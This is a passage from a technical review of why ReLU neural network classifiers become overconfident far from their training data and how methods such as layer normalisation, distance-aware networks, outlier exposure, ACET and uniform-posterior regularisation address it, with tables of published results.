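| 100 | 11.8 | 99.999% | 76% | 51.2% |
| 1,000 | 101.8 | 100% | 99.996% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1,001.8 | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |

A fixed temperature T divides the slope by T but doesn't make it zero, so confidence still approaches 100%, only farther from the data. A temperature high enough to keep confidence at 60% at x = 1,000 also reduces it to almost 50% at x = 2, where higher confidence may be justified. To keep confidence from approaching 100%, the temperature would have to rise with distance.

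Linear growth in the logits is correct for the Gaussian classes discussed earlier. But a ReLU network's logits grow linearly whatever distribution produced the data, even if the exact posterior approaches equal class probabilities far from the data.

### Scaling noise until the network is certain

The theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes extreme, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each image to make a network 99.9% confident in some class. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained by their own method, ACET, which penalises high confidence around noise images. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

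| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary network | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Over 95% confident after clipping, ordinary | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Over 95% confident after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Every network eventually became certain as its inputs were scaled up, including those trained to avoid it. ACET, one such training method, enormously increased the scaling factor needed for handwritten digits but less than doubled it for house numbers. On CIFAR-100, it did not change the median scaling factor.

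The results on clipped images need careful interpretation because a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values above 1, so clipping leaves a mostly white image with dark specks. The two kinds of network also received different images, because each network has its own scaling factors. The comparison is fairest on CIFAR-100, where the median factors are equal, and the difference after clipping is also largest there.

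### Where the theorem doesn't apply

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a valid image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a network will be overconfident on any valid image. The evidence for overconfidence on valid images comes from experiments. According to the supplement to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions*, an ordinary digit classifier had up to 99.60% confidence on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, though its average confidence on them was 49%.

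The theorem also does not cover points between modes. In the four-cluster example, the midpoint of class B's modes is the origin, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged. A ReLU network could assign the correct probabilities there and still become certain further out, and a large error there would not imply poor predictions elsewhere.

The theorem applies more realistically to unbounded measurements than to images. For example, a laboratory value recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) describes an earlier theorem by Ulmer and Cinà for this case. Under certain conditions, multiplying a single input variable by a large enough factor also drives a ReLU network's confidence to 1.

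### Normalisation, smooth activations and transformers

Some networks rescale their features before computing the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has length √d for d features, however large the input was. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logits then remain bounded, so confidence can't tend to 1. Batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training set, but not on new inputs, which may be arbitrarily far away.

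Bounded logits can still give extreme confidence. With 512 normalised features, the feature vector has length 22.6. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, their logits can differ by up to 11.3, which is enough for a confidence of 99.999%.

Normalisation earlier in the network can help too. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. In this limit, the average prediction over random initialisations is a weighted sum of kernel values, which measure how strongly training on one input changes the output at another. Without layer normalisation, the kernel grows with the size of the input, and some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. A single normalised layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the kernel bounded,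 so the average prediction stays bounded too.

Ziomek and colleagues also show that other weights with the same training loss can give unbounded outputs despite layer normalisation, so the guarantee depends on which weights training produces. The guarantee doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and it applies to an average over initialisations rather than to one trained network. Finite networks still behaved as predicted. On one-dimensional test functions, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. In networks trained on small proteins, layer normalisation raised the share of variance explained on larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50 and barely changed it on small ones.

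Smooth activation functions don't by themselves prevent unbounded logits. Ziomek and colleagues show that GELU and Swish, two popular smooth alternatives to ReLU, approach ReLU for large inputs. The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't formally cover networks that use them, because these networks aren't exactly piecewise affine, but there is little reason to expect them to behave differently very far from the data. The hyperbolic tangent, however, stays between −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded if the last hidden layer uses it.

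The evidence for transformers is experimental. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained residual networks and transformers on two sets of medical records. They then multiplied one variable of each test record by 10, 100 or 1,000 and tested whether low model confidence could identify the altered records. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for this detection.

| Records | Network | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
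|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Residual network | 0.479 | 0.306 | 0.132 |
| Intensive care | Transformer | 0.517 | 0.561 | 0.717 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Residual network | 0.256 | 0.155 | 0.105 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Transformer | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.618 |

The residual networks became more confident as the records became more extreme, as the theory predicts, but the transformers became less confident. The transformers were still close to chance or worse at the smallest factor, which is probably the most common in practice.

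Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's attention and activation functions, which aren't piecewise affine. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, may explain it better, since smooth activations alone would still let the logits grow. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also prove that a network with a linear last layer can become completely certain only if at least one of its final features grows without limit, so they add a penalty for extreme features to the detection score. On the intensive care records scaled by 1,000, this raised the residual network's result from 0.132 to 0.936 but the transformer's only from 0.717 to 0.735, presumably because few of the transformer's features were extreme, which would fit the layer normalisation explanation.

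Normalising only during training is less effective. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) hold the length of the logit vector constant in the training loss and report large improvements in detecting unfamiliar images (*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*). But the loss doesn't limit the logits a ReLU network produces for new inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used this training and obtained an area of only 0.317 on retinopathy records scaled by 1,000.

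### Networks that return to a uniform answer

Radial basis function (RBF) networks provably become uncertain far from the data. Hein and colleagues consider a network whose logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the x_l are the training examples, the w_kl are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades. Far from every example all the logits approach zero, and the softmax of equal logits is uniform. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let W be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

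r² ≥ (1/γ) log(W / log(1 + Kε)).

With three classes, γ = 1, W = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this distance is 3.2. Making W a thousand times larger increases it only to 4.2. The guarantee depends only on the distance to the nearest example, so it also covers a gap between two modes if the gap is wide enough for the chosen γ.

The network needs a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. For photographs, the distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things. Designers therefore prefer to measure distance between features from a deep network, but the guarantee then holds only if unfamiliar inputs have features unlike those of the training data.

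### Feature collapse

Feature collapse, described in the previous section, removes that guarantee. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues demonstrate this with two Gaussian clusters in the plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed among the features of one class. Later layers cannot distinguish that point from a member of the class, because they receive the same features for both.

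Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and returns to its prior where nothing is similar. The training objective penalizes a large determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. This determinant shrinks as the features become more alike, so the objective itself encourages feature collapse.

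The remedy is to bound how much the network h can change distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound prevents different inputs from having identical features, and the upper bound keeps the network smooth. The earlier encoder violates the lower bound because it keeps only x₁ + x₂.

van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could identify house numbers. With the constraint, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. However, the constrained versions used a Wide ResNet and the others a VGG network, so the architecture may account for some of the gain. The problem remains current: *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) names feature collapse as a cause of overconfidence and uses a similar constraint against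 it.

### Distance-aware networks

Three well-known methods combine such a constraint with an output that depends on distance or density in feature space, and each needs only one pass through one network.

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centre for each class and measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest centre. It penalises gradients that differ from a fixed size.
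- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It uses residual connections for the lower bound and spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances, for the upper one.
- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) applies spectral normalisation too, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the features. Low density in this mixture indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the ordinary softmax indicates ambiguity between classes.

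If the lower bound holds, inputs far from the data have features far from those of the training examples, and all three outputs reflect this distance. The bound is hard to guarantee. DUQ's penalty is only a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that it is slow and sensitive to its weight in the loss. A residual layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 0.9, the layer can still shrink distances to a tenth of their original size, and ten such layers can shrink them to a ten-billionth.

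For images, the lower bound can't hold everywhere. The Wide ResNet of van Amersfoort and colleagues turns a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values into 640 features, and any continuous map into fewer dimensions must give some different inputs the same output. They also found that batch normalisation layers in trained networks stretched distances by factors of up to about 12. SNGP constrains only the convolutions, so its upper bound doesn't cover these layers. Even a perfect constraint would preserve Euclidean distance in pixel space. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that this distance may be a poor choice for high-dimensional data.

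SNGP can also become too certain in gaps between clusters. It approximates the Gaussian process with a linear model that has a fixed number of random features, and such a model's uncertainty shrinks everywhere as data accumulate. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty was high in an empty interval between two groups of data after training on 1,000 examples, but after a million examples from the same distribution it was as low in the gap as near the data. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high in both cases. On CIFAR-10, DUE ran 3% slower than an ordinary softmax network.

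Postels and colleagues found that DUQ, SNGP and DDU detect unfamiliar data well but are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) cites benchmarks in which methods such as SNGP had a higher calibration error than ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also warns that the reliability of these methods depends on architecture and training choices.

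### A classifier joined to two density models

Meinke and Hein obtain an explicit guarantee without constraining the classifier. Their formula, described earlier, mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform answer according to the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They model each density with a mixture of 100 Gaussians and train these together with the classifier. It follows from the formula that

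P(k | x) ≤ (1/K) [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) p(x | in)/p(x | out)].

This bound does not depend on the classifier's logits, so it holds even for a ReLU network that is certain far from the training data. To make the density ratio tend to zero, Meinke and Hein require every Gaussian in the unfamiliar mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the familiar one. The wider tails then dominate at a large enough distance, for which their theorem gives a formula.

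In the simplest case, the familiar and unfamiliar mixtures are each a single Gaussian with the same centre, and the unfamiliar one is twice as wide. With ten classes and λ = 1, every class probability in two dimensions is at most 11% at points more than 4.0 standard deviations of the familiar Gaussian from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, that distance rises to 75 standard deviations, while a typical familiar sample is about 55 from the centre.

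Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. One could apply this bound at a midpoint between modes, where it would be low if the fitted density of familiar data were low enough. They applied it to noise images, finding the largest ball around each in which the bound kept the confidence in every class to at most 1.1/K. They then searched each ball for an image that would make a network more confident than it typically is on familiar images. On all five datasets, the search always succeeded against an ordinary network and an ensemble. It never succeeded against their method, as their proof guarantees, and succeeded in at most 3.5% of cases against ACET. The comparison favours their method because they used its guarantee to choose the balls.

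The method raised test error only slightly on CIFAR-10 (from 5.6% to 5.8%) and on three easier datasets (by 0.1 percentage points). On CIFAR-100, error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the method loses no accuracy. The mixing formula never changes which class is most probable, so the loss must come from training. Rashid and colleagues object that the method needs a density model of the inputs, which is harder to learn than the classification itself.

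### An added class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues avoid the density model by adding one class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary added class doesn't solve the problem, because its logit also grows linearly and may lose to another class. Their method, PreLoad, instead uses the logit

z = Σ_i w_i g_i(x)² + b,

where the g_i(x) are the network's final features and all the weights w_i are positive. As the features grow, this logit grows quadratically and must eventually overtake the others.

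They prove that, for any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 along a ray. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the added class becomes the most probable in almost every direction, provided that no two features have identical rows in any region's matrix. This condition is stronger here than in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. If the features come directly from ReLU units, it fails whenever two of them are inactive in the same region, because both rows are then zero. However, the proof only requires that one feature keeps growing.

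Neither result gives the distance at which it takes effect. Suppose one feature has size t, the leading class has a logit of 5t, the other original classes have logits of 0, and the added class has a logit of 0.01t² − 10. The added class becomes the most probable only when t exceeds 502. At t = 100, the network is still practically certain of the leading class. Beyond 502, the original classes keep their relative odds, so discarding the added class and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 would restore the overconfidence.

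Rashid and colleagues tested PreLoad on noise images scaled by 10,000 and on points 10,000 units away in random directions. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many of the unfamiliar inputs it accepted. PreLoad and DDU accepted none, while an ordinary network accepted at least 99.4%. A network with an ordinary added class was unreliable, accepting an average of 20% of the scaled noise images over five runs for CIFAR-10. The reported spread matches one run that accepted all of them and four that accepted none.

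The results were different for more realistic unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the percentage of inputs accepted, averaged over four test sets of real or rendered images and two of noise.

| Training set | Ordinary network | DDU | Ordinary added class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 70.6 | 35.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
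| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

DDU made no errors far from the data but accepted between 8% and 66% of these inputs. The comparison puts DDU at a disadvantage, because Rashid and colleagues fitted its mixture to the features of their ordinary network, apparently without spectral normalisation. DDU also had no unfamiliar images in its training data, whereas both added-class methods trained on 300,000 of them. PreLoad did about as well as the ordinary added class, so the quadratic logit seems to matter only at great distances. The low acceptance rates in the table probably come from training on the unfamiliar images.

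## Training for uniform predictions away from the data

A network's output away from the data is arbitrary because no training loss applies there, so one direct remedy is to add such a loss. Researchers choose inputs away from the data and train the network to give each of the K classes a probability near 1/K on them. The usual form of this uniform-posterior regulariser is

total loss = E_in[−log P(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log P(k | x)].

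The first average covers the labelled training examples, and the second, weighted by λ, covers the chosen off-data inputs. The second term equals log K plus the KL divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution, so it is lowest when the prediction is uniform. The methods differ mainly in where the off-data inputs come from.

### What the loss teaches

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that this loss is lowest when the predictions follow the formula that Meinke and Hein built into their classifier. The formula is a weighted average of the posterior for familiar data, with weight p(in | x), and the uniform prediction 1/K, with the remaining weight. Here p(in | x) is the probability that x is a familiar input if off-data inputs are λ times as common as familiar ones. A regularised network has to learn this mixture from samples,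 so it has no guarantee where there are no samples.

The formula disagrees with the exact posterior wherever off-data inputs greatly outnumber familiar ones and the exact posterior isn't uniform. In the four-cluster example, this happens at 0.3 from the origin towards A, as calculated earlier. It also happens at the origin if A and C move far enough away to make B practically certain there, because the loss still trains the model to give each class a probability of one third. A test at the midpoint of the original layout can't reveal the disagreement, because the exact posterior is uniform there.

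The best argument for accepting such errors is that the KL divergence of a uniform prediction never exceeds log K, which is 1.10 for three classes. No other fixed prediction has a lower worst case. In the earlier example, where a ridge is 11 energy units too low, the model gives B a probability of 99.7% at a distance of 0.3 from the origin, and the divergence is about 5.6. A uniform prediction would reduce it to 1.07. But where the network would have extrapolated correctly, the regulariser makes its predictions worse.

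Sampling the off-data inputs uniformly also introduces a problem that density models have. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier for telling familiar inputs from uniform noise ranks inputs by their density. An ideal network trained with this regulariser therefore becomes uncertain below a certain density, and that threshold depends on the choice of coordinates. On images, it may also remain confident about simple unfamiliar pictures that have high density.

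### Generated inputs near the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, showed why the location of the off-data inputs matters with a two-dimensional example. They trained a small network on two Gaussian classes and 100 off-data points. When they spread the points over a square from −50 to 50, the network remained overconfident around the classes. When they used a square from −20 to 20, which made the points about six times as dense, the network was confident only near the data and uncertain across the rest of the larger square.

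Lee et al. (2018) concluded that off-data inputs near the edge of the data are the most useful for training, and trained a GAN to produce them. The usual GAN loss rewards the generator for samples that resemble the data, while an added term rewards it for samples on which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform. Together, these terms favour samples at the low-density edge of the data. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give uniform predictions on the generated samples.

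This design has a weakness in the gaps between modes. The added term rewards inputs on which the classifier is already uncertain, so it steers the generator away from a low-energy ridge, where the classifier is confidently wrong. A generator meant to correct that overconfidence would need a term that rewards inputs on which the classifier is confident.

Lee and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many pictures of rooms and other scenes it rejected. The share rejected rose from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers and from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. However, they tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, ran Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and used one model for all test collections.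 On CIFAR-10, the generator raised the average area under the ROC curve only from 88.1% to 89.6%.

Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, train a generator that does seek inputs on which the network is confident. Other terms keep its samples varied and close to the data, so that they fill the gaps between training examples. The network then learns to move towards the label prior at each generated sample, with a weight of

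1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance to the nearest training example and ℓ is a chosen scale. The weight is zero at a training example, 39% at a distance of ℓ and 99% at 3ℓ, which protects correct predictions near the data.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 for networks with dropout and from 0.26 to 0.14 for ensembles, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.17 for SWAG, a method that samples network weights. It also lowered the ensembles' accuracy from 52% to 48%. Willette and colleagues had found that pushing the class probabilities directly towards uniform reduced accuracy, so they trained an extra output to set the temperature instead. In their regression tests, removing the term used to find confident predictions made little difference on most datasets. Placing samples in gaps in the data may therefore matter more than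 searching for the worst errors.

Pseudo-inputs can also be made without a generator. Before training the main network, Segonne and colleagues move training examples downhill on an estimate of the data density. They then train the network's predicted variance towards a prior at these pseudo-inputs. In a simple regression example, pseudo-inputs near the data were enough to correct the variance further out. Their method covers regression and generative models, not class probabilities, but the same pseudo-inputs could be used to train a classifier. In the four-cluster example, the origin is a local minimum of the density, so some examples moved downhill would end up there. Segonne and colleagues think samples at such minima may be wasted, but training is needed there to correct predictions at the midpoint.

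### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues use a large collection of real images or texts as the off-data inputs and call this outlier exposure. They continued training already trained image classifiers for a few epochs with λ = 0.5. The classifiers for the three collections of small images received outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, from which the researchers removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. The other classifiers received ImageNet pictures from classes outside the test sets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over several unfamiliar collections, for a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence.

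| Training set | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The test collections were separate from the training outliers, so what the networks learned transferred to new kinds of input. For instance, the house-number classifier became better at rejecting emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. Text classifiers also improved.

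Results were weaker than the averages on images similar to the training data. Detection of CIFAR-100 images by a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, but detection of CIFAR-10 images by a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly changed, from 75.4% to 75.7%. A scene classifier's detection of scenes from new categories improved only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 images from the large collection worked almost as well as all of it, while using the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Lee and colleagues had seen a more extreme case, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers learned to recognise house numbers rather than unfamiliar images in general. Its rejection rate rose from 13.7% to 99.8% for house numbers but fell from 14.0% to 10.5% for pictures of rooms and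 other scenes.

Outlier exposure also improved calibration on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues used equal numbers of each and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. Outlier exposure reduced the root-mean-square calibration error for CIFAR-10 from 19.4% to 9.3%, with the temperature tuned in both cases. Even a uniform prediction is overconfident by this standard, because the confidence of a ten-class network can't fall below 10%. Rescaling confidence so that 10% becomes zero reduced the error further, to 6.7%. These figures depend on the half-and-half mixture, which few applications would match.

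The method can also correct the likelihood paradox. Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a PixelCNN++ density model of CIFAR-10 with a loss that required a higher density for familiar images than for outliers. The area under the ROC curve for detecting house numbers as outliers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. The resulting model is no longer a pure density estimate, because its ranking of images also reflects the choice of outliers.

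The main drawback is lower accuracy when familiar classes appear in an unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with outlier exposure. The exposed network was better at detecting new classes in most tests, but when familiar classes appeared in a changed form, its accuracy was more than 10% lower across their test sets. One would expect this, because outlier exposure teaches a network that a large set of inputs has no informative label. A hospital that expects images from a new scanner might lose more from the lower accuracy than it gains from better detection of unknown diseases.

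### Noise and worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues use artificial noise so that they don't have to choose a collection of outliers. Half of their noise images are training images with the pixels shuffled, and half have random pixel values. They blur all the images and stretch the contrast, which gives the noise some of the smoothness of photographs. Their simpler method, CEDA, penalises the network's highest log probability on these images. Half of each training batch is noise.

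A network can learn to recognise one kind of noise without becoming uncertain about anything else. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the pattern and detected new kinds of input no better than before. ACET makes such memorisation harder. For each noise image, it searches for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalises confidence on that image. The table shows the average confidence of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The search for adversarial noise was five times longer in testing than in training.

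| Images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Training with CEDA lowered the classifier's confidence on ordinary noise to 0.1, the minimum possible, but its confidence stayed close to 1 on adversarial images near the noise. ACET brought confidence close to 0.1 on both, and its test error of 8.44% was slightly below the 8.87% from ordinary training. Neither method made the classifier less confident on images from CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms. The area under the ROC curve for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with ACET.

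ACET therefore solves the problem its loss targets, overconfidence around noise, but not the harder problem of overconfidence on unfamiliar photographs. Outlier exposure improved the result in the same CIFAR-100 comparison by more than five percentage points. The networks differed, but the contrast supports the view that training outliers need to share the structure of the inputs one wants to detect. Training on noise remains useful for detecting sensor faults and corrupted files, which natural images may not represent.

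### Uniform samples from a box

Park and Matsumoto apply the common loss to their energy model to remove the low-energy ridge, and call the method valley regularisation. They draw off-data inputs uniformly from a box 1.5 times as wide as the range of the data. At each sampled input y, they compute the class probabilities from the energies at the lowest noise level and add

λ × [−(1/K) Σ_k log softmax(−E(y))_k].

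They chose λ separately for each number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | 2–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 55 |

In the main experiment, with five dimensions, the regulariser greatly reduced the midpoint KL divergence but didn't always make the predictions close to uniform. The divergence fell from 17.32 to 0.003, 0.042, 0.030 and 0.156 for the four seeds (the average of 0.058 mentioned earlier). If the network favours one class and splits the rest evenly, a divergence of 0.156 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for that class, compared with the exact value of 33%.

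Park and Matsumoto first used λ = 1 for five dimensions. Three of the four seeds worked, but the fourth gave the bimodal class 90%, with a divergence of 0.97. They raised λ to 1.5 after seeing this. The average of 0.058 therefore comes from the same seeds and query that guided the choice of λ, and new seeds might do worse.

The results at other settings are less favourable. The next table gives the midpoint divergence for each seed with three classes.

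| Dimensions | Distance scale 1.0 | Distance scale 1.5 | Distance scale 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.747, 0.135, 0.088 | 0.092, 0.089 | 0.103, 0.004 |
| 5 | 2.138, 1.338 | 3.956, 0.004 | 0.003, 0.042, 0.030, 0.156 |
| 10 | 4.000, 2.584 | 5.762, 2.277 | 4.606, 5.083 |

In five dimensions at a scale of 1.5, one seed succeeded almost perfectly and the other failed. In ten dimensions, every seed failed, with average divergences of 3.3, 4.0 and 4.8 at the three scales. These are far below 17.32, and Park and Matsumoto describe the error as suppressed but not eliminated. Confidence barely changes, though. With the same even split of the remainder, a divergence of 3.3 still corresponds to a confidence of 99.7%, and 4.8 to 99.97%.

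The regulariser also raises the average divergence on inputs drawn from the data. In two dimensions at a scale of 2.0, it rose from about 0 to 0.044. In five dimensions it rose from around 10⁻⁷ to around 10⁻³, and with seven classes it reached 0.033. The mixing formula predicts increases of this size. If the ordinary classification loss has a weight of 1, even a perfectly trained network would have a divergence of about 0.035 in the two-dimensional case and 0.003 in the five-dimensional one. This suggests that most of the increase comes from the loss itself, because some off-data samples land in the outer parts of the clusters, and that better training would not remove it.

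Park and Matsumoto did not test the regulariser on real data, leaving it out for the breast cancer, iris and wine datasets. For the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, their formula gives a λ of about 10⁸, which destabilises training. They recommend choosing λ with a held-out set of queries far from the data if such queries are likely, and using λ = 0 otherwise.

### Why it fails in ten dimensions

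At the midpoint, the exact posterior and the regulariser's target are both uniform, so a conflict between them can't explain the failure in ten dimensions. Park and Matsumoto attribute the failure to a vanishing gradient. They argue that the regulariser's gradient shrinks exponentially as the softmax saturates (one class's probability approaches 1), and that λ must grow exponentially to compensate.

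The loss doesn't behave this way. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k, which is −E_k here, is

P(k | x) − 1/K.

When a three-class network is certain, the regulariser's gradient is at its strongest, 2/3 for the favoured class and −1/3 for each of the others. It vanishes when the prediction is uniform. Park and Matsumoto tried GradNorm, a method that adjusts loss weights automatically, but it failed because this gradient vanished as the loss reached its minimum.

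Two variants of the loss would have the vanishing-gradient problem. One is the penalty on the highest log probability that Hein and colleagues use. If a network gives three classes 98%, 1% and 1%, the derivative of that penalty with respect to the favoured class's logit is 0.02, compared with 0.65 for the loss of Park and Matsumoto. The other variant is a loss computed with a small floor under the probabilities. Such a floor seems to limit the reported KL divergences. The formula in the paper doesn't include one, but if the code does, the gradient would vanish.

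The chosen values of λ don't fit the explanation well either. At a distance scale of 2.0, the exact rise in energy from a single mode to the midpoint grows by 12.5 per dimension. If the energy gap between the classes, ΔE, grew equally fast, a signal proportional to exp(−ΔE) would require λ to grow by a factor of about 270,000 for each added dimension. Between five and eleven dimensions, λ grows by a factor of only 37 in total. Park and Matsumoto allow for this with an adjustable coefficient in the exponent, which would have to be about 0.05 to match the chosen values.

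Sparse sampling is a more plausible cause. A central box half as wide as the full box holds 25% of its volume in two dimensions, 3.1% in five and 0.1% in ten. In high dimensions, most uniform samples therefore fall near the outside of the box, and few land between the modes. With a box from −5.4 to 5.4, the nearest of a million samples would typically lie about 0.006 from the midpoint in two dimensions, 0.5 in five and 2.5 in ten, the last being about six standard deviations of a cluster. Each sample near the centre then has to count for more, which would explain why λ must grow. Between five and eleven dimensions, the share of samples in the central box falls by a factor of 64, not far from the 37-fold rise in λ. The two-dimensional test by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since the same number of samples worked in a small square but not in a large one.

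However, sparse sampling doesn't explain how the error changes with the number of classes. The table gives the average midpoint divergence of the regularised model in ten dimensions, with two seeds per entry.

| Distance scale | 3 classes | 5 classes | 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.29 | 4.69 | 5.62 |
| 1.5 | 4.02 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 2.0 | 4.84 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

At a scale of 2.0, the regulariser nearly succeeds with five or seven classes, although the samples are just as sparse as with three. The vanishing-gradient explanation fails here too, because the unregularised networks with five and seven classes were also highly overconfident, with average divergences of 19.4 and 20.1. The ridges of several bimodal classes may partly cancel, as they do without the regulariser, which would leave the regulariser less to correct. But at a scale of 1.0, more classes make the result worse, so cancellation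 can't be the whole explanation.

Drawing some of the samples from lines between training examples would test whether sparse sampling is the cause. If it is, the error in ten dimensions should fall greatly without any change in λ. Park and Matsumoto suggest a new loss that acts directly on the logits to preserve the gradient, but this would probably help less, since the existing loss already has a strong gradient wherever a sample lands on the ridge.

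### Interpolated and softened labels

Mixup averages two training inputs, and their labels, using the same random weights. The new inputs lie between training examples, but mixup does not treat them as unfamiliar. Willette and colleagues cite earlier work in which the resulting gradual transitions between classes improved calibration.

Between two modes of the same class, mixup trains the classifier towards certainty instead of uniformity, because a point halfway between two examples of class B is labelled B with certainty. In the four-cluster example, pairs from A and C also meet at the origin, and they are four times as common as pairs from B's two modes. The average label there is therefore 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, which is fairly close to the exact posterior. But at 0.3 from the origin towards A, the average label gives A only about 48%, while the exact value is 99.5%. If no pairs from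 A and C met between B's modes, mixup would reinforce B's ridge. The average label at a point depends on which pairs of examples cross there, not on the density of each class.

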